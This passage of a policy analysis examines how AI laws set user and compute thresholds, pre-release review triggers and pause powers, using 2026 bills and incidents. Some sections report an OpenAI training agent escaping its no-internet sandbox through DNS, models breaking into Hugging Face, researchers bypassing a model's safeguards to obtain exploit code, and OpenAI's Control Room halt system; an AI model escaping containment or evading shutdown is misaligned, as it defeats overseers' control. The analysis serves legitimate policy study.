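Both depend on knowing what people use the model for. A developer that sells API access may not know, and it could put "not for medical use" in its terms without checking. A hospital using the model does know, so Raman and colleagues would have those who build a model into a service disclose its uses, and those who supply the model disclose whom they serve. A list of uses is also easy to draft too narrowly. New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted tools with human oversight, although Raman and colleagues point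 out that studies show such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

### Stopping just below the line

Companies near a threshold have a reason to stay below it, and some of the best evidence that they do comes from French labour law. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms bunched just below 50 employees and that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50. Without such rules, one would expect the number to fall smoothly as firm size increases.

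The economists compared this pattern with a model of how large the firms would otherwise have grown. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP. The GDP estimate is much less certain than the bunching itself because it depends on how wages adjust, and it falls to 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. Some of the bunching may also come from firms that employ 52 people and report 49, which is still avoidance but needs a different remedy.

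For AI, there are more arguments about how developers could avoid thresholds than data on whether they do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways to avoid compute thresholds but documents no actual cases. Using an existing model to help train a new one can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations might then need only 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, with similar capabilities. A developer can also use roughly 100 times less compute in training and make up for it by using 100 to 1,000 times more whenever the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust for these reductions, though they admit that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

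Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest a worse outcome, in which developers train a model up to the threshold and stop, leaving it more error-prone than it needed to be. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where a better model is worth far more than a safety report costs. It is more plausible for a company whose model is already close to the threshold and good enough to sell.

An employer can stay below a 50-employee threshold by not hiring a fiftieth person. A chat service has less control over how many people use it, but it can keep a waiting list, cap free accounts, or choose a counting method that gives a lower figure. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the duties at the threshold cost. No company would turn away paying customers to avoid a 30-million-won fine, but one might to avoid a yearly audit. Companies have less reason to stay below any one threshold if the rule adds duties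 in several small steps.

### Averages, affiliates and exits

Averaging user counts over several months prevents one unusual month from determining whether the duties apply. If a service has 600,000 users in one month, then 800,000, then 1.3 million, then 900,000 for three months, its six-month average is 900,000. With a threshold of one million, a monthly test would impose the duties in the third month and lift them in the fourth, while the six-month average would not trigger them. Because an average responds slowly to rapid growth, a rule could also apply at once to any service that reaches double the threshold in a single month.

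To stop a company from avoiding a threshold by splitting itself up, the rule has to add the parts together. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, so three sister companies that each spent $400 million on AI would together pass the $1 billion mark. Its compute threshold includes the compute used for later substantial modifications as well as for the original training run. A rule that counts users also needs to add them up across versions of a model.

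Exit rules determine how long duties last after a system or company falls below the threshold. The Digital Services Act requires a full year below its threshold before duties end. A rule could also set the exit threshold lower than the entry threshold, for example entry at a million users and exit at 800,000. The FRONTIER Act has a similar effect because it counts spending over a 36-month window. A developer that spent $100 million on AI in each month of 2026 and nothing afterwards would still have at least $1 billion in the window until March 2029, so it couldn't leave the tier by pausing its spending for a quarter.

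Finally, the number goes out of date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets an official change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, only to raise them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to regulate more companies. But if dangerous models become cheaper to train, the official can't lower the thresholds to cover them, so Congress would have to.

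Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace a threshold's measure as well as its number. California did something similar when it dropped the user count from its transparency act, but the count was in the statute, so the legislature had to pass another bill to remove it. That bill also needed a two-thirds vote because it was to take effect immediately.

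## Release rules: what must be checked before access widens

A release rule is meant to get a model checked before more people can use it, so it has to apply before there are new users to count. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that offers a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the prior year. That test may suit a bill about shutting down established systems, but a release rule that used it could never cover a new model, which has no revenue from the year before its launch.

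A check that takes 30 days has to begin at least 30 days before access widens. At that point the developer knows the model's training compute, its test results so far and the launch plan, but nobody knows how many people will use it. The rule therefore has to depend on a decision the developer makes, or on a number of users at which the developer can stop adding more. It could apply when the first third party gets access, when the developer reaches a cap on users that only the regulator can lift, or when the developer announces general release.

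### Three possible triggers

A regulator enforcing a first-access rule needs to know when the developer opened the first outside account and what the account was for. The developer knows this weeks ahead and can easily give notice. Without notice, the regulator might learn of a small deployment only from a customer or an employee. The check must rely on tests by the developer and hired evaluators, since the model has no ordinary users yet.

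This trigger needlessly burdens developers whose models will never reach many people. A model for 12 hospitals would need the same check as one for 100 million people. A compute threshold would exempt most of these developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. But even frontier developers may have urgent reasons to give a few outsiders early access. If a 60-day review had come before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, the partners would have started repairing software flaws two months later.

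Under a cap, the developer could give the model to, say, 10,000 people and would need approval to add more. The number then limits use of the model instead of recording it. The regulator needs a rule for counting users and current figures from the developer's logs. The developer can comply because it controls the accounts. It can't control who uses published weights, so the rule would have to treat publication as exceeding any cap.

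The first 10,000 users also provide evidence, but it is limited. Even if none of them comes to serious harm in the first month, the true monthly rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 30,000 people harmed in a month. Early users may also be more expert than later ones, which would make the real risk harder to detect.

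A cap mainly burdens products that are popular and harmless. If 2,000 people sign up each day, the developer reaches the cap after five days. If it applies for approval on launch day and the regulator takes 30 days, it has to turn people away for the next 25. The developer can avoid this by applying 25 days before launch. A low cap therefore works much like a review before release for any product its developer expects to be popular.

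General release is the easiest event to observe, because the regulator can see the launch and try to sign up. But an announcement on launch day leaves no time for a check, so the rule would have to require notice, perhaps 30 days ahead. The trigger should also be opening access rather than announcing it, or a developer could avoid the rule by quietly opening a sign-up page. By general release, there may be months of evidence from a preview. This trigger burdens the fewest developers, though it still covers a model that is open to everyone but has almost no users.

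The weakness of requiring checks only before access widens is that selected customers already have the model. If one of them could use it to build a weapon, the check needs to happen before any customer gets access.

### Four ways round a release rule

A developer can try to avoid or postpone a check in several ways. How well these work depends on the trigger and on how carefully legislators write it.

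| | First access | Cap on users | General release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| widening access in small steps | can't avoid the first check, but no later step triggers another | works only if the count restarts at each step | works well |
| calling the release a test or preview | works if the rule exempts evaluation too freely | fails if testers count as users | works if the rule relies on labels |
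| splitting one model into versions | works if the first check covers later versions | works if each version has its own cap | works if the first check covers later versions |
| selling through an intermediary | fails, because the intermediary is a third party | works if the intermediary counts as one user | works if only the developer's own launches count |

A rule based on general release is the easiest kind to avoid by widening access in small steps. If a partner programme starts with 50 organisations and doubles every month, it will have 204,800 after a year, and the developer can still truthfully describe it as a programme for approved partners. Such a rule therefore also needs a cap on how large a limited release can grow.

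If a cap counts everyone with access, a developer can't avoid it by calling the release a preview. Under a first-access rule with an exception for evaluation, the developer could claim that its customers are evaluating the model, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 accountants. Limiting the number of testers and the length of the test would be better than dropping the exception. Without it, outside testers would have to wait for the government's check, even though their findings would help the government carry it out.

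A developer can avoid a cap on users by splitting a model into versions, unless the rule counts users across all versions. Even with a combined count, a cap won't stop a developer from removing safeguards for people who already have access, because the number of users doesn't change.

A developer with one customer can reach millions of users if that customer is an intermediary. For example, the developer might sell its model only to a phone company that builds it into every handset. A first-access rule covers the sale to the phone company, but under a cap the regulator would count one customer unless the phone company reported its users. To avoid waiting for those reports, the regulator could count the maximum number of users the contract allows. A contract with no limit would exceed the cap on the day the companies signed it. This would give the developer a reason to put limits in its contracts,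 and the regulator could read those limits before the product went on sale.

### Checking again after a substantial modification

A single check can't cover the changes a developer later makes to a model. The developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools, remove a safeguard or open access to a much larger group. A duty to repeat the check after a substantial modification covers these changes, including the removal of a safeguard, which a cap would miss. It also covers access that grows in small steps, but only if wider access counts as a modification.

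The words "substantial modification" also leave a gap, because a developer can make a large change through many small ones. Suppose a rule requires a new check when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10 points. Ten updates that each add 3 points would raise the score by 30 without a new check. If the rule instead compared each update with the last version the regulator checked, the fourth update would trigger a check, because the total gain would be 12 points.

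Proposals differ on who decides what counts as a substantial modification. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines the term and would leave the detailed criteria to a federal official. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, which Khan reproduces and analyses, calls for "clear thresholds" for rechecking later versions but doesn't set any. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a new review before developers deploy a model they have substantially modified. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations, so the department would probably have to define the term.

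The developer understands each change best, but it has the most to gain from calling the change minor. A regulator that had to approve every update would have a long queue, since developers may change a product every week. It seems best for the developer to send a short notice of each change and for the regulator to have a few days to demand a full check. Most notices would need no response. If the developer left out something important, the regulator could use the notice as evidence against it.

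Urgent repairs need a separate rule. If someone finds a way to defeat a model's safeguards, the developer should be able to fix the problem at once, even if that means retraining part of the model. A 30-day wait would leave the public exposed to the flaw. But retraining can weaken safeguards in other areas, so the regulator should still be able to check the repair afterwards.

### The triggers in current bills

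The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has the earliest of the customer-based triggers. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025. It applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody may deploy such a system unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request, which can include the weights and training data. The fine is at least $1 million a day.

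Under the bill, to "deploy" a system is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". The phrase "provide access to" suggests that the drafters meant to cover API customers too, though a developer might argue that a model available only through an API never leaves its custody, because the weights stay on its own servers. Unlike California's definition, the bill's has no exception for evaluation, so giving the model to a single outside tester would count as deployment.

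Despite the heavy fine, the bill requires very little before release. The developer has to take part in testing, but the model doesn't have to pass, and the developer could release it as soon as it had joined the programme, without waiting for the results. The programme would send the developer a formal report, but the developer wouldn't have to act on it. The results would mainly serve Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing.

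The bill also doesn't define "substantially modifies", even though anyone who substantially modifies a covered system for use in commerce counts as a developer. A bank that trained such a system further on its own records might therefore have to join the programme, and it would have no clear way to tell whether it had to.

The SAFE AI Act applies earlier, because its discussion draft would require government tests even before internal deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*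 (2026). A test required before staff can use the model would usually take place long before wide use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further still on 30 November, calling for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An assessment before training has to rely on forecasts because there is no model to test yet.

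The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent verification organisations playing a large part in the evaluations. Targeted News Service carried Sen. Adam Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The effect of the approval requirement depends largely on what counts as release, since a model such as GPT-5.6 can have more than one release date.

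| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | When the check applies | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, sent to committee in September 2025 | before any access outside the developer's custody | participation in government testing |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | before first release and after a substantial modification | to follow the reviewers' recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
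| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | before internal or external deployment | to meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, introduced on 3 December | before release | approval |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The latest action that Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists for the Risk Evaluation Act is its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit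 to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

### Reviews that can't block a release

OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the evaluation and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

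Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that such a review would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If CAISI were too busy, the model would be released unexamined. Even a finished review would put pressure on the developer only through publicity and later liability. Khan thinks that pressure could be enough for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, since paying damages afterwards doesn't undo them.

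CAISI could quickly run out of review capacity. Suppose five developers each submit one model or substantial modification a month, and CAISI has four teams that each need 30 days for a review. The teams would receive about 60 submissions a year and could finish reviewing about 48. If permission is automatic after 30 days, roughly one submission in five would be released without a finished review. Developers could raise that share by all submitting in the same week.

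Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. This would help with a sudden rush but would not solve a lasting shortage. In the example, the queue grows by one model a month. After about four months, a newly submitted model would wait 30 days for a free team, and its review would then take up the entire 30-day extension. CAISI would need a fifth team, or the rule would have to cover fewer models.

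Money alone may not provide that team. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Khan thinks that with this much funding, the harder problem would be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. The House draft relied on voluntary guidelines from CAISI. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that Congress should not pass the draft without somewhat stronger federal powers.

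The American AI Security Act gives its reviewers more power than OpenAI's blueprint does. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible extension of another 30, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. But the act has the same weakness as the blueprint, because the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time.

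Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never answering, and the developer would have no decision to challenge in court. Khan also accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. A deadline would do less damage if the period started only when the reviewers had the model and all the documents they needed. Otherwise, a developer could submit incomplete records and let the time run out.

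### Vague standards and sharp lines

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Developers cannot easily evade a standard like this by staying just inside a limit. It can also cover dangers nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, as ordinary negligence law does.

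However, a developer may not know whether it has complied with a rule until an official or a court decides what the rule means, which can take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. OpenAI's blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, which might cause the same problem.

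Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to lawmakers in the autumn, sets a much more precise threshold for blocking a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

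These numbers are hard to apply because nobody can measure the damage an unreleased model will do. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 5% chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $10 billion. The possible damage is ten times the limit, but the expected damage is $500 million, half the limit. Two judges could disagree about whether this finding allows the government to act. They could also disagree about whether the harm is "imminent" if the attack would probably come a year after release.

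Precision matters more in the trigger for review than in the safety standard, because the developer must recognise, before any official is involved, that it has to submit a model. Evaluators judge whether the model is safe enough during the review, when they can weigh evidence and the developer can respond. A rule could therefore require review before a model reaches its 10,001st user and still use a broad standard for the decision.

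Secret criteria remove this advantage. If a developer can't find out which models need review or what they must achieve, its only safe course is to ask the government before every release. The government's answer works as a licence, even if the law doesn't call it one. Critics said this happened with GPT-5.6, although the June executive order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

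Some secrecy has a purpose. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and details of a test for hacking or biological weapons could help an attacker. The government can keep the questions secret while publishing which models it tests, what kinds of ability it looks for, how long it has to finish testing and how a developer can appeal.

An explicit licensing requirement can be unclear too. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and high-risk systems to get approval before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

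The Senate negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model, and giving companies a right to challenge the decision. The government would then have to show a judge which standard the model had failed, which would be hard if the developer had never seen the criteria.

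## Pause rules: what has to stop, and for whom

A pause rule may take effect when a model has no users or a hundred million, so it has to specify whether the developer must stop training the model, stop giving new users access, or switch it off for existing users.

### Three kinds of pause

| Pause in | What stops | What may continue | What the rule should measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| training | further training, and perhaps tests in which the model uses tools | customers' use of released models | training compute or capability |
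| further release | access for new users | use by existing users | who has access when the pause begins, and how much they use the model |
| existing use | answers to some or all users | any uses the order still permits | what depends on the model |

A threshold based on users can't trigger a pause in training, because an unreleased model has no users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a capability threshold instead. If a model in development reaches the "Critical" level, the company requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary, though Fortune adds that the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy.

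A pause in further release requires a list of who had access on the day the pause began. GPT-5.6 was in a similar position in June 2026, when only about 20 companies could use it, although Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI expected to add more the following week. Use can still grow after the list is frozen. If each of the 20 companies went from 100 agents to 10,000, the model would do 100 times as much work with no new customers. A regulator worried about accumulating mistakes would also need to cap tokens or agents.

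A regulator can count the users before pausing existing use, but the number is a poor guide to how serious the effects would be. In the earlier example, three million hobbyists would have to stop drawing dragons for a while, whereas 300 hospitals would need another way to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive based on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all its customers from both models that night (Kahn, 2026). Its other models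 stayed available.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results from the developer's own tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. In August, five senators complained in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that the two sides had settled the matter out of public view.

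While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users of Anthropic's own services got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic gave no date for customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

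### Why a bar on foreigners became a withdrawal for everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The senators' letter gives the same explanation.

The explanation is plausible because a provider sees an account, a payment card and an internet address, none of which establishes citizenship. An American on holiday in Paris was still allowed to use Fable 5, while a French engineer working in Ohio was not. A provider going by their internet addresses would have concluded the opposite.

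Even a good nationality check would have failed at this scale. If Fable 5 had 50 million foreign users and the check wrongly admitted 1% of them, 500,000 people would have had access that the order forbade. Mythos 5 had only selected partners, who could probably have checked their own staff within days. A ban on certain people is therefore much easier to enforce during a limited release than after a general one. When Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June, access was again limited to selected organisations, from a list that the government had approved.

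The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 open to Americans. But it would have had to collect proof of citizenship from everyone who wanted to use it, most of whom would never be affected by such an order.

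The order could have been much narrower if it had restricted a use instead of a group of people. The government could have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests, not only the suspicious ones, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 until the flaw was fixed. Everyone could then have kept using Fable 5 for other tasks. But this approach relies on the same kind of classifier that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The dispute still ended similarly, with a stronger classifier and no nationality check.

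Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model, Fable 5, had been out for three days, so the number probably counts everyone who could have used it rather than everyone who had. Fable 5 was in broad deployment from the first day if the measure is access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people had used it, and few organisations could have come to depend on it by then.

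### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were self-imposed and mainly concerned research. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold, as did many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The scope of these measures depended on what a model could do and which tools it had.

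The September pause began after an agent in one training run, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended that run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further.

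OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that connected the training environment to the outside.

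In September, the original run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Yet in August OpenAI had described a rule that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

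In November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job has an identifier, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system signals Control Room to end the job, the job stops getting output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier approvals to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

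The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. In September, the agent had to set its script to wait up to 19 seconds for the chatbot's answer, so it might have asked one or two more questions in another 35 seconds. Most of the two and a half hours went by before anyone gave the instruction. A law that set a time limit for halting a model would therefore also need one for deciding to halt it.

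### A company's own computers and everyone else's

OpenAI can stop a research job quickly because the job must go through software that OpenAI controls. Raj reports that OpenAI's customer-facing servers are even more centralised and already have systems for taking models down. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore quickly stop responding to customers, but it doesn't control what their software does next.

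Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when the model stops answering. The company now has two incomplete databases and no agent to finish the job. Other customers' software may switch to a rival's model within a second. Their work continues, but the danger remains if the rival's model has the same dangerous ability.

When a reseller runs the model, the developer has to get the reseller to stop it too. A pause order therefore needs to cover the reseller, and the developer needs a complete list of the services that give people access to the model. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

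Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. This probably includes a cloud company that resells the model, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights a year earlier. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by retraining the model under another name. The order would still not bind the stranger, whatever the stranger did to the copy.

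### Proposed powers to stop a model

| Proposal | What allows the government to act | Who decides | Does the scale of deployment matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (July text of a bill under revision) | imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | no |
| Anthropic's draft bill | imminent risk above a harm threshold | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | no |
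| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | an incident that has already occurred | Department of Homeland Security | yes, through revenue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | the system's capabilities | a new federal agency | no |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This power covers all frontier developers, including those too small for the "large" tier. A model with no users can pose such a risk, though the number of users could be evidence of how likely the harm is.

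The order could apply to particular people, uses or channels, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could therefore repeat the bar on foreigners or order the narrower restriction on cybersecurity requests. Every order would need a timeline for compliance, which could have given Anthropic more than the one evening it had to comply in June. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the danger against what users would lose.

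A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, unless the Secretary followed it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a pause of that length could begin and end without a judge examining it.

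The bill would also make this power the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June controls, because the government could have presented the bypass as an ordinary export concern rather than a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures for harm but would require a judge to decide before anything has to stop. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it would also bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this change, because it lost its newest models for 18 days under the kind of order the bill would prevent. The Center for American Progress, which does not sell models, also wants any temporary power of this kind to come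 with judicial review, mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the only one of the four in which scale matters, because of its $500 million revenue test. It would require covered companies to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. The government could order them to act only after an incident, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

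The bill would probably have given the government no power over Fable 5 in June. The model was too new to meet the revenue test, though the department might have treated it as part of a larger Claude service. The bill's list of incidents also doesn't include a way around a model's safeguards. The revenue test would exclude a free service with a hundred million users. The coverage could change, because the department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies distribute their models' weights.

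*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit a system because of what it can do, whether it is a single copy in a laboratory or a public service. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

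The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new regulator had rules and a review process in place. The sponsors' summary sets no threshold for "advanced". Because the pause covers development, people could presumably keep using existing models. But if the regulator found that one of these models met the definition of superintelligence, the ban would end its use, however many people relied on it. The regulator would also have to supervise the model's destruction, but could do so only for the copies it could find.

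### When many people depend on the model

The longer a regulator waits to pause a model, the more harm the pause does. In the hospital example, the model wrongly delays urgent care for six patients a day, or one in 10,000. If the hospitals went back to an older method that makes this mistake for five patients in 10,000, an 18-day pause would mean 432 more wrongly delayed patients. If the regulator had paused the model during a trial at three hospitals, the number would have been about four.

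A pause causes more disruption as a model gains users, but whether it also prevents more harm depends on the danger. If the model has a hidden bias, each new hospital that uses it adds to the harm that a pause would prevent, so the case for a pause may stay about as strong. If the worry is that one user will build a weapon, the risk may level off after the first million users while the disruption from a pause keeps growing. A developer could then make a pause somewhat harder to justify by growing quickly.

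Unpredictable pauses also make American models riskier to depend on. The senators' letter argues that customers and allied governments may turn to Chinese models if they can lose American ones without notice. It cites the share price of a Chinese AI lab, which roughly doubled after the June suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but a hospital choosing a supplier would reasonably consider the risk of a sudden pause.

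Acting earlier would make a pause less disruptive, but some problems appear only later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A pause at that stage affects almost only the developer. OpenAI has also argued for limited, monitored deployment, so that a developer can pause or roll back a model before access expands. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government learned of the Amazon researchers' method only afterwards.

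A partial restriction can reduce the disruption caused by a late pause. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several for the department to consider, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to an earlier version. In June, people who lost access to Fable 5 could go back to the Claude models they had used the week before. Going back would be harder after two years, when the old model might be gone and customers' software might no longer work with it. An earlier version may also have the same flaw.

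Continuity plans would help most where a sudden stop could hurt people. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill addresses some of these concerns by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and by requiring a company under an order to warn users where practicable. But it doesn't require customers to have a backup.

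A law could add that duty for serious uses, and require developers to keep the previous model running for a set period after replacing it. If the 300 hospitals had practised with a backup that wrongly delayed two patients in 10,000, the same 18-day pause would add 108 cases instead of 432. The backup would also need enough capacity. If every hospital chose the same rival model, its developer would have to take on 60,000 patients a day at very short notice, so the hospitals would need to practise switching together.
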